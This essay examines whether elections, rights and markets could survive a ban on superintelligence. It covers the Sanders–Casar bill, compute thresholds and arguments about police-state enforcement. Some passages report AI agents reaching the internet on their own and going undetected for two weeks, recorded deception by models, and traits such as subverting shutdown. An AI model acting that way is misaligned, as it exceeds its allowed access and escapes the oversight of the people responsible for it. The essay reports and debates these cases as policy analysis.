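# Could Democratic and Market Institutions Survive a Ban on Advanced AI?

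## What would be banned, and what it means for a ban to be stable

Artificial superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several large AI companies have said they intend to build it. Since 2025, a growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed making it a crime to build, in one country or everywhere. According to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*, the idea goes back to debates early this century, when writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that a self-improving AI could become too advanced for humans to oversee. Opponents doubt that any government could enforce such a law for long, or that a government able to enforce it would still be democratic. Defenders answer that democracies already ban many dangerous things, and some add that superintelligence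 would threaten elections and markets more than a ban would.

A "ban" here means a legal prohibition on developing specified AI systems, with no fixed end date, while other AI stays legal. A "pause" is a halt meant to be temporary, whether or not it ends on time. The main American bill contains both, and commentators often confuse them.

The best-known call for a ban is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial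 Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would delay superintelligence, possibly for decades.

The signatories did not say which body would certify a scientific consensus, how public support would be measured, or how an official could tell that a half-built system would become superintelligent. The lack of such a test is the hard part for a legislator, because a criminal law has to describe something a prosecutor can recognise, preferably before the system is finished.

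### Training a model and running it

One way around the problem is to regulate the size of the project rather than the intelligence of the result. An AI model is first trained and then run. In training, a developer passes a huge amount of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer makes small changes to those numbers until the output improves. This takes weeks or months in a large data centre. Afterwards, anyone who has the finished parameters can run the model, which means giving it questions or tasks and computing the answers.

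Engineers measure the computation for both training and running a model in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. As a rule of thumb, training the usual kind of language model takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Running the model takes about 2N FLOP per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes roughly 10²⁵ FLOP to train and about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce each token. With as much computation as the training run used, the developer could generate about 50 trillion tokens.

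The difference matters to a government because training on this scale is hard to hide. A good AI chip from 2023, sustaining about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need nearly 800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand of them would need about a month, but they would also require a building, a power supply and purchase orders. The finished model, however, is a file. At two bytes per parameter, the example above takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and a single well-equipped server can run it.

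A compute threshold is therefore appealing. It sets an amount of training computation above which the law forbids a run or requires the developer to report it. The European Union's AI Act already imposes extra safety duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley on testing advanced systems defines them by a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and would let the Secretary of Energy propose another definition for Congress to approve, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial legislative record.

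A threshold measures computation, though, which is only a proxy for ability. Developers keep finding methods that reach the same ability with less computation. They can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem, and they can train a small model on the output of a large one. Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human proposes an accounting rule meant to deal with some of this. It would count every computation that could have changed a given output, including the computation used to run the model, prepare its data, and produce any earlier AI output that went into it. The count would stop only where a human contributed a significant change. An auditor would need extremely good records to apply this rule.

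### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most developed attempt to turn all this into law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence, which it defines in two ways.

One definition of superintelligence compares AI systems with people. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that shows, or that someone could easily modify to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The bill as introduced seems to be narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering a system that beats human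 performance in most domains or tasks. An AI that equals a competent professional in law, programming and medicine, and does poorly elsewhere, might well count as superintelligence under the summary but would not under the later wording.

The other definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A system that was worse than people at most things could still meet this definition if it were good enough at, say, breaking into computers. A British private member's bill rests on a similar idea. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that it would curb AI that can seriously damage national security by displacing or subverting "relevant human authorities". ControlAI, the campaign group behind the bill, says in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it sees a domestic prohibition as a first step towards an international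 agreement.

Besides the permanent ban, the American bill would pause "advanced" AI, which according to Stan means any system whose training took 10²⁵ operations or more. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about twice that, so the pause would start at a scale the industry passed years ago. It would take effect at once and last until a new federal department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, with no fixed end date. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing minimal rules.

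The new body, a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence with a board of expert advisers, would handle most of the oversight afterwards. It would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life cycle and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies would need a charter from it to build or sell advanced AI. They would also need to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This resembles the licensing of drugs or nuclear plants more than a plain prohibition.

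The sponsors propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals who violate the ban, which they compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They propose what they call the "corporate death penalty" for organisations, a phrase that normally means forced dissolution.

A final clause would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The department would work on this with the State Department. But the domestic ban would not depend on other countries agreeing to one. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an agreement abroad.

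### Whether the ban would reach AI already in use

The bill's list of banned traits has drawn the sharpest criticism. Besides superintelligence itself, the bill would outlaw any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, who reviewed the bill for the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, counted six such traits and pointed out that a system with any one of them would be banned. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use. The first trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to get past restrictions and hack into computers.

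Schlangen objects that AI companies already have systems like this, and that the sponsors have said so. Their press release for the bill stated that today's models can hack into computers in this way and "can automate research to build smarter AI". He also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In November METR found that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and it attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. One could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen thinks the sponsors' word "automate" makes that argument unnecessary. He also objects that the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known and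 serious risk, and with AI it is often unclear before training which abilities a model will have.

The sponsors describe a different target. Sanders, as quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), wants to ban "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. On this account, the permanent ban targets future machines, and current products can stay in use once a regulator has checked them. The sponsors' summary gives this reading some support. Officials would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and destroy only superintelligence, so a model with a forbidden trait could presumably stay in use once the trait was removed.

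Schlangen still has the stronger argument about the wording. The sponsors base their case for acting now on present systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the senator's office, dwells on an incident in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents gained access to the internet on their own and sent each other tens of thousands of messages. The company took nearly two weeks to discover it. In the release, Casar says that AI models have become "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and then that Congress should immediately ban systems "too powerful to control". Together, those remarks make it hard to conclude that current models are outside the ban. A court could narrow some of the listed capabilities. It might hold, for instance, that automating AI research means automating all of it, and American courts do tend to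 resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It is less clear how a court could narrow the capacity to deceive humans, since researchers have recorded deceptive behaviour in many existing models.

Casar has since talked about a narrower ban. Early in November he posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. In an interview released on 11 November he said that a "skinny bill" against it would be an important priority in the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had announced a related measure in September. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* that it would forbid self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational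 Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also called the ban temporary.

A ban on self-improvement would regulate how models are developed, so it would not cover a powerful model that people had built by hand. It would also be hard to define. Programmers at AI companies use AI to find errors, write code and run experiments, and the law would have to draw a line somewhere between that and a model that designs its successor unaided. When the interviewer asked Casar how his ban would work, he referred to the larger bill. According to Schlangen, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears in that bill once, without a definition.

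The scope of the ban determines what sort of government it would need. If the law forbids only training runs above some very high threshold, few organisations in the world could break it. Officials would have to know where the large stocks of chips are and what their owners use them for, but nearly everyone else could ignore the law. If the law instead forbids possession of any system able to deceive people or modify its own functions, it applies to a hospital that rents a model, a university laboratory that adapts one, and a student with a downloaded copy. Officials would have to test software for these abilities and look for files on private machines, and firms would have to give up tools they already rely on. Both laws might be called a superintelligence ban, but people who argue that a ban would be cheap to enforce usually have the narrow law in mind, while those who argue that it would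 need a police state are usually thinking of the broad one.

### Three separate questions

Even with the scope settled, people who debate whether a ban "could work" are often answering different questions.

The ban itself is stable if it stays in force and people obey it for years or decades. It can fail through repeal or through evasion, as when companies secretly train models beyond the threshold while the law remains in place. Lifting a ban is not always a failure, though. The prohibition in the 2025 Statement is meant to end if scientists reach a consensus on safety and the public agrees, whereas the Sanders–Casar ban is permanent.

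Institutional stability means that elections, rights, separated powers and markets keep working while the ban is in force. This is separate from whether the ban itself lasts. A dictatorship with informers in every data centre might keep a ban going for fifty years, while a democracy might drop one after a single election, which would show that its elections still work. The two kinds of stability can conflict because healthy institutions let voters change their minds, courts strike down statutes and companies argue for repeal, and any of these could lead to the end of a ban.

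Another question is whether liberal institutions would survive the AI that the ban forbids. Writers on this subject use "liberal institutions" to mean market economies under democratic government, with individual rights and limits on state power. If these institutions would survive superintelligence largely intact, then any liberty and income they lose under a ban should be weighed only against the technology's other dangers. If superintelligence would destroy them, even a rather intrusive ban might leave them better off. Judging a ban therefore requires comparing the harm from enforcement with the harm from advanced AI.

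Many economists and philosophers write about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could do that while falling well short of superintelligence, so a narrow ban that covers only superintelligence would leave it legal. Machines could then do most of the paid work even in a country that enforced its ban perfectly, with whatever effects that has on wages, taxes and votes. A ban that also covers precursors would hold back more of this change, but officials would have to police far more software.

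### The law in December 2026

None of these proposals is law. Sanders and Casar's bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress when they introduced it, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), and it will lapse when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech at the start of December, but the speech had no legal effect because only the president can declare one. It was part of what Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, described as a political playbook built on human survival and a superintelligence ban. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, expects him to try again in January with a Senate majority behind him. He would still need President Donald Trump's signature or a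 two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposes any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins. In Britain, private members' bills like the one on superintelligence very rarely become law.

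## The view that a lasting ban would fail or require a police state

Some economists, AI researchers and policy writers think a ban on advanced AI would get harder to enforce every year, even if one of these bills became law and most large countries passed something similar. They expect that governments would eventually either give up the ban or watch their citizens so closely that they would no longer be liberal.

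### An indefinite pause, step by step

Matthew Barnett gives the fullest version of this argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), an essay he wrote for an online debate about whether to pause AI. The essay is about a pause with no end date, and Barnett says he is quite uncertain about the costs and benefits of a brief one.

He first explains how a temporary halt could become a lasting one. Some past moratoriums on technologies ended quickly and others became lasting bans, and he expects a halt on AI to be extended by default, partly because nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe. Many people who want a halt fear that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. If the law requires proof of safety before work resumes, he doubts that companies could supply it within decades. Another reason is what he calls the compute overhang. Chips keep improving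 during a halt, so when it ended developers could put much more computing power to work at once, and AI might improve very abruptly. Legislators would foresee that the jump would grow the longer they waited, which would make them more tempted to keep waiting. A halt would also attract supporters with other motives, such as fear for their jobs, who would want to keep it whatever the safety researchers found.

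He next argues that countries would have a strong incentive to break a ban. If AI can substitute for human labour, a country that builds it effectively gains an enormous number of workers, and he thinks it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He points out that governments cannot even stop one another from becoming tax havens, which offers far smaller gains. He concludes that a long halt would need very strong global coordination, "probably a world government", and that creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join.

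Up to this point, the enforcers would mainly have to watch other governments and a few very large companies. That changes if advanced AI becomes cheap. Hardware costs keep falling, and so does the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Using one estimate of the computation the human brain performs, he reckons that training a human-level system could eventually cost about a million dollars at 2023 prices, and that the finished system might run on a consumer device. As evidence that this is possible, he cites the brain, which uses about 12 watts and weighs 1.4 kilograms.

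Governments could slow hardware progress by restricting chip production. Algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that need less computation, would be much harder to stop because it comes largely from small experiments and ideas posted online. Officials would have to stop people from running small experiments and publishing the results. He thinks this would take "an unprecedented global monitoring apparatus" and a police force to suppress what people ordinarily regard as free speech. He concludes that a global police state is plausibly the only way to keep up an indefinite pause for "more than a few decades", though he admits that this is uncertain and depends on hard questions about how well humanity can coordinate.

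Matthew Barnett also puts the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. He counts any legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable end date. The restrictions could be temporary, and they could be safety rules too strict for anyone to satisfy rather than an explicit ban. He defines advanced AI as AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent thought. That falls short of superintelligence, so a law that banned only superintelligence might not count. His estimate is also not the probability of a police state, because it would include a case in which ordinary laws delayed advanced AI by fifteen years and a legislature then repealed them.

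### The vulnerable world hypothesis

To illustrate the kind of policing he has in mind, Matthew Barnett quotes a vignette by Nick Bostrom. Everyone in it wears a "freedom tag" around the neck and may not take it off. The tag is covered in cameras and microphones, and it continuously uploads video and sound for computers to interpret in real time. When the computers detect something suspicious, they send the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" reviews it. The officer can question the wearer through the tag, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.

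The vignette belongs to a more general argument about all technology, which Bostrom makes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. A government could have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would have remained everywhere. He expects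 it would have resorted to paid informants, frequent raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring. He calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the pessimistic one law and order break down completely.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

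The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law. The world lacks a reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when national security is at stake. People have very different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

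A society could leave this condition through much more effective policing, much stronger global governance, or both. Which it needs depends on the technology. If any small group can cause a catastrophe, a treaty between governments is not enough, and somebody has to watch individuals. If only powerful states can cause one, a few governments need different incentives, and making private citizens wear cameras would do very little. As AI gets cheaper, the danger spreads from powerful states to small groups, which strengthens the case for a police state. Cheap AI would in one respect be harder to police than easy nukes, because few people want to blow up a city, but plenty would build a forbidden AI system if they expected to get rich from it.

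Bostrom analyzes the freedom tag but does not campaign for it. A reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of his vulnerable world hypothesis, complained that it treated him as an advocate of positions he "merely analyzes", and the complaint seems fair. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says that a general ability to deal with something like easy nukes would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases already in place before the invention was made. But he also says that his argument does not settle whether more surveillance or a stronger world authority would be desirable overall.

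He suggests narrower measures for particular dangers. For example, governments could require background checks in some biology laboratories, and a few closely monitored firms could supply synthetic DNA so that customers did not need their own machines. He calls a general halt to technology "exceedingly unpromising", and thinks a successful one would do enough harm to count as an existential catastrophe in its own right. A ban on one kind of AI would be much more limited. The hypothesis applies to such a ban only if advanced AI becomes cheap enough for small groups to build and dangerous enough that a few violations would be disastrous. Someone who doubts either condition can accept everything in the paper and still reject the claim that a ban would require a police state.

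### Whether such a regime would ever end

Matthew Barnett thinks the damage from worldwide policing would outlast the ban and could include persistent distrust and corruption. He cites Germany, writing that political culture differed only slightly between east and west before the country was divided, but that people in the east are still substantially more likely to vote for socialist politicians decades after reunification. He imagines a totalitarian culture surviving in a similar way.

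This is weaker evidence than he needs. It suggests that a regime can affect what people want from government long after it falls, but it does not show that informers, censorship or the fear of them survived. Voting for a socialist in a free election is an ordinary democratic act, and East Germany held a free election within months of the fall of the Berlin Wall.

East Germans also had West Germany next door, and the economist Bryan Caplan thinks outside influences like that are a large part of what makes totalitarian regimes hard to sustain. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he worries that a future regime might not face them. According to the core of his argument, which he quoted on the economics site Econlib (2005), a totalitarian state can last only if it keeps finding new leaders who will carry on the system. While free countries exist, it has to let potential leaders learn from them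 or fall dangerously behind. That contact demoralises the future leaders, because they can see that other people live better. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could shut out such influences altogether. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* also argues that free countries can spread freedom by example. The West's success helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe, and democracy in Spain and Portugal probably encouraged its spread in Latin America. Under a world government, people would have no freer country to compare with their own.

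In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admitted that this involved guesswork. He also warned that people who turn to world government to handle catastrophic risks could easily be preparing the way for something worse. His estimate covers every possible cause, so it can't be used to work out how much an AI ban would add to the risk.

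A ban that rested on a treaty might add very little to the risk of lasting totalitarianism. Two rival powers that inspected each other's data centres would still have separate armies and leaders, and good reason to publicise each other's failures. The pressures that Caplan describes would weaken only if the enforcement body began to absorb its members, or if they all adopted such similar controls that people had no freer country to look to. He also names a technological danger, anything that helps a regime solve the problem of succession. Advanced AI could conceivably do that, for instance by running the police and the civil service and always following the rulers' orders. In the comments on *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a defender of the essay grants that there is a decent argument for preventing AI because it enables totalitarianism, but adds that building a totalitarian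 state to stop one would be self-defeating.

### A monopoly on the forbidden technology

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks a ban could concentrate power even without mass surveillance. He argued this in a late 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball objected to the institute's Statement on the grounds that scientists cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating. Somebody has to build the system, or large parts of it, and study it under tight restrictions. During a ban, only a specially approved group could legally do this. Ball said this would create a monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind", which could also be dangerous.

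Tegmark replied that governments could treat AI as they treat medicines. Companies would have to show that their products met safety standards, and independent experts with no financial stake would judge the evidence. This would keep many companies in the business. But the proposal does not fully answer Ball, because if the experiments themselves are dangerous, approval before sale comes too late, and a regulator would have to decide who may run them.

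Ball's objection is strongest against a ban that is supposed to end. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the Statement, recorded an exchange about it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball said there that he would have "remained silent" if the signatories had just said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition that it stay forbidden until proven safe. A permanent ban like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill would not license anyone to build superintelligence, at least on paper. Mowshowitz rejected the choice he thought Ball was offering, between building superintelligence as soon as possible and creating a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. Another participant pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power in this way.

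Ball does not think power would stay dispersed without a ban. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us". He sees open-source AI, which people outside the big companies can obtain and adapt, as one possible remedy, and he fears that early regulation could damage it and lock society into a worse arrangement. He also said that open-source AI might turn out to be terrible, and that nobody yet knows enough about the technology to take big steps. Ball made these arguments before he announced a move to OpenAI, which Axios reported in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), and he now has a professional interest in the question.

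### A ban that only some countries keep

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the 2023 debate on pausing AI, has two objections to a global pause and considers either one sufficient. First, she thinks the world is unlikely ever to agree on a pause that does what its supporters want. Each government could gain a great deal, economically and militarily, by staying out or by signing and then cheating, and many governments will not believe that the danger is as great as pessimists say. Second, she thinks a successful pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny too likely.

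Belrose instead expects a pause in one or more Western countries, which she thinks would be harmful for different reasons. Illegal laboratories could stay in those countries and rent computers abroad. The researchers who cared least about safety would be the most willing to work for foreign companies. Researchers who obeyed the law would have to test their ideas on older models, which she considers a poor way to learn how to make new ones safe. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so ending it could cause the sudden jump in ability that supporters had hoped to avoid. As other countries caught up, the paused countries would have to choose between resuming work and threatening their rivals.

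None of this requires a police state, but the argument does depend on Belrose's view that developers make AI safe mainly by trying things on current systems and correcting what goes wrong. If they instead need years of basic research before they can safely build the next generation, even an imperfectly enforced pause might help.

The economist Robin Hanson is also sceptical of pauses, largely because, he argues, past attempts to slow or pause big changes have typically blocked them indefinitely. The number of countries, firms and other organisations that can afford to make, buy or rent powerful AI is rising fast, so a regulator would have more of them to supervise each year. Hanson also sees little reason to think that dramatic gains in our ability to control AI are close, so he expects the extra time to achieve little, though supporters of a pause could take the same point as a reason for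 caution. He thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone soon, and he puts more trust in making people and companies liable for the damage they cause. However, liability is not much use after a catastrophe, because there may be nobody left to sue or compensate.

### How much depends on the length of the ban

The argument that a ban would require a police state is much stronger for a fifty-year ban than for a ten-year one. Officials would need to watch students and hobbyists only once ordinary equipment was good enough to train an advanced system. That would happen sooner if AI got cheaper faster than expected, but not as soon as the ban began. The overhang and any effect on political habits also grow with time. Caplan's argument about succession concerns periods long enough for one set of rulers to replace another.

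Other parts of this view apply from the start of a ban. A country that secretly broke a two-year ban could gain an important lead, so states would need some way to check on one another even during a short ban. The monopoly that worries Ball would begin as soon as a government approved one group of researchers and excluded the rest. But neither problem would require monitoring private conversations.

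This argument depends heavily on the claim that temporary halts tend to be extended, because without it there is little reason to oppose a short ban. Katja Grace disputes that claim in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks the risk of a halt to AI lasting for an extremely long time is low, since people are unlikely to forget about a technology that is supposed to be so valuable. Wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects the opposite, because AI progress currently depends on enormous investment, which may be difficult to restart once investors lose momentum, whatever the law then allows. But a collapse in funding would presumably also slow the search for cheaper methods, so a ban that caused a long AI winter would be easier to enforce than one under which thousands of well-paid researchers kept looking for ways around it.

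Some proposals would last much less than "a few decades". The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers think people can slow superintelligence but cannot prevent it. A delay of about fourteen years is not an indefinite pause unless governments keep moving the date. The argument applies far more strongly to the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill. The 2025 Statement falls somewhere in between, because nobody knows how long a scientific consensus would take.

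### Failure and tyranny as alternatives

Critics often say both that a ban would fail and that it would lead to tyranny. Matthew Barnett writes that his point about coordination is either an argument that an indefinite pause is infeasible or a statement about how much harm the attempt would do, and he thinks it counts against advocating a pause on either reading. That is reasonable, but the two objections cannot both count in full. If governments abandon the ban after fifteen years because they refuse to build a world police state, the ban will have failed without creating one.

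Let *p* be the probability that governments would build the oppressive regime a lasting ban is said to need. Let *T* be the harm done by that regime, and *F* the harm done by a ban that simply lapses. The expected harm is then *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Stronger evidence that countries will never cooperate so closely lowers *p*, and with it the tyranny's contribution. The tyranny can still account for most of the expected harm if it is bad enough. If *p* is 1% and *T* is a thousand times as large as *F*, it contributes about ten times as much as the lapse. But this result depends on *p* being as high as 1%, and critics who think a lasting ban is politically impossible may have trouble defending even that. Belrose avoids the double counting because she treats tyranny as what would follow if she were wrong about feasibility.

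One commenter on *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* thinks *p* is tiny because states and their citizens "will almost certainly prefer not-pausing to totalitarianism". Someone replied that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, and that governments have grown enormously over two centuries. These facts are a good reason to take the possibility of tyranny seriously, but they give little reason to think that existing democracies would choose it for the sake of an AI ban.

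The algebra leaves out the possibility that governments go a long way towards a police state and the ban fails anyway. Officials who discover evasion may well ask for more powers before they recommend repeal, and they may keep those powers afterwards. A coalition might also fight a war against a country that refused to join and still not stop it. The public would then suffer both harms, and it would be correct to add them. Judging how likely this is requires knowing how governments behave when people start to evade a ban, which one cannot infer from the falling price of computation.

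Matthew Barnett agrees that a global police state would be preferable to an AI catastrophe, the harm a ban is meant to prevent, if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell far short of that standard. He found the main arguments for catastrophe abstract and detached from the behaviour of real systems, and GPT-4 seemed to him to understand ordinary morality about as well as an adult. The deception that researchers have since recorded in AI models and the OpenAI incident of July 2026 make it harder to call the worry purely abstract, though they do not show that a catastrophe is imminent.

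He ends with the philosopher Bertrand Russell as a warning. Between 1945 and 1948 Russell, previously known for his pacifism, argued for threatening Moscow with a nuclear strike unless it accepted a world government, because he believed that nuclear annihilation was otherwise inevitable. Russell was wrong about that and later changed his mind. His mistake is a good reason to distrust anyone who thinks that only a world government can save us. It is also a reason to hesitate before assuming that only a world government could keep rival states from building a dangerous technology, although nuclear bombs have always needed materials that are much harder to get than computers.

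## The view that ordinary institutions can carry a ban

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied abandoned technologies for the research group AI Impacts, thinks people who expect a long halt to AI to end in dystopia are repeating a mistake that someone could have made about nuclear power. No American nuclear plant begun after 1978 opened until 2023. Someone who heard this in 1978, when many people thought nuclear power was the energy source of the future, might have guessed that a war, an economic collapse or a police state was coming. Instead, a regulator that was then three years old kept tightening its rules until new plants no longer made commercial sense. The country probably lost some growth, and nearly everything else went on as before.

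Writing in 2023, partly in answer to Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose, Heninger gives more weight than they do to an undramatic outcome in which rules stifle AI research and society otherwise gets by. He does not expect this to happen by itself. Successful bans on frightening technologies have taken serious effort to win and maintain.

### Stopping one field

Belrose expects AI researchers to move to countries without a ban. Heninger doubts that much of the field would go with them. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, because it needs educated people, investors, dependable courts and the prospect of profit all at once. When regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually does not reappear abroad, and countries that flout international rules are bad at attracting one. He also thinks preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because once someone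 has built a thing, other countries can copy the design, hire people with the skills and see that it is useful.

This distinction helps a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built, but does little for a ban on "precursor" systems, which companies already sell. The argument about clusters is harder to apply to AI, which has at least two clusters, in rival countries. Most downloadable models are Chinese. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander put downloadable models 6 to 12 months behind two of Anthropic's strongest. An American ban would also slow Chinese laboratories if they are mostly copying, but if they can now invent for themselves, only an agreement that covered both countries would stop the field.

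Heninger admits that AI is harder to regulate than most technologies because people can do the research remotely, a finished system can be sent as a file, and simple economic models predict an enormous advantage for whoever uses it. He replies that a government can prosecute researchers where they live as well as where they work, and that American law reaches far beyond the country's borders. For example, an American court tried the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried although he had moved himself and his business to the Bahamas. Most proposed rules also apply to hardware, which is much harder to move than software. He adds that politicians do not know whether the promised economic advantage is real, and that they have heard similar promises about technologies that came to nothing. This last reply is weaker now than it was in 2023, because Trump's speech to the United Nations suggests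 that at least one head of government believes the promise.

The police state Matthew Barnett describes would become necessary only once training became cheap. Heninger replies that training methods improve because money and talented people go into improving them, and that a long ban would send both to other industries and dramatically slow algorithmic progress. How much it slowed would depend on where the important ideas come from. If they come from companies that test thousands of variations on expensive chips, a government could prevent most of these ideas by closing a few large laboratories. If a theorist working alone could discover a far more efficient way for machines to learn, the money would matter much less, and officials would have to watch what theorists publish.

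AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which a colleague based on Heninger's case studies, explains how ordinary rules can hold back a technology worth billions of dollars. A company that defies a safety regulator risks its standing as well as a fine. The regulator gets blamed for approving something that goes wrong but gets little credit for approving something that goes well, so it has good reason to refuse. And when few people are allowed to use a technology, it stops getting cheaper and better, which makes it even less attractive.

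The colleague doubts that all of this extends to AI. Society would have gained from the technologies Heninger studied, but it is unclear whether any one company or government could have captured the gains, so perhaps nobody was strongly tempted to pursue them. AI companies clearly expect to capture the gains from AI. An inspector can recognise a half-built reactor, but might struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. Also, two nuclear plants are roughly twice as worrying as one, whereas a single powerful AI might endanger the whole world. If so, a ban that worked only as well as nuclear regulation would not be good enough.

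### Persuading each new generation

Heninger reports that Matthew Barnett thinks existing institutions might manage a 50-year pause by steadily tightening the rules, but that a 1,000-year pause would need something more dramatic. Their views are closer than they first appear, because most of Heninger's historical evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years. Heninger considers this evidence useful for thinking about a 100-year ban, but says there is much less evidence about a 1,000-year one.

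Heninger doubts that a police state would do any better over such a period. In his account, people can build an institution that lasts for a generation, but no institution survives beyond that unless they convince the next generation that it is worth keeping. A police state needs officials to run it, and once even the elite stop believing in it, nobody will keep it going. He calls this his oversimplified model of what happened to the Soviet Union. He concludes that an institution with less power to compel people but more success in persuading them is more likely to last.

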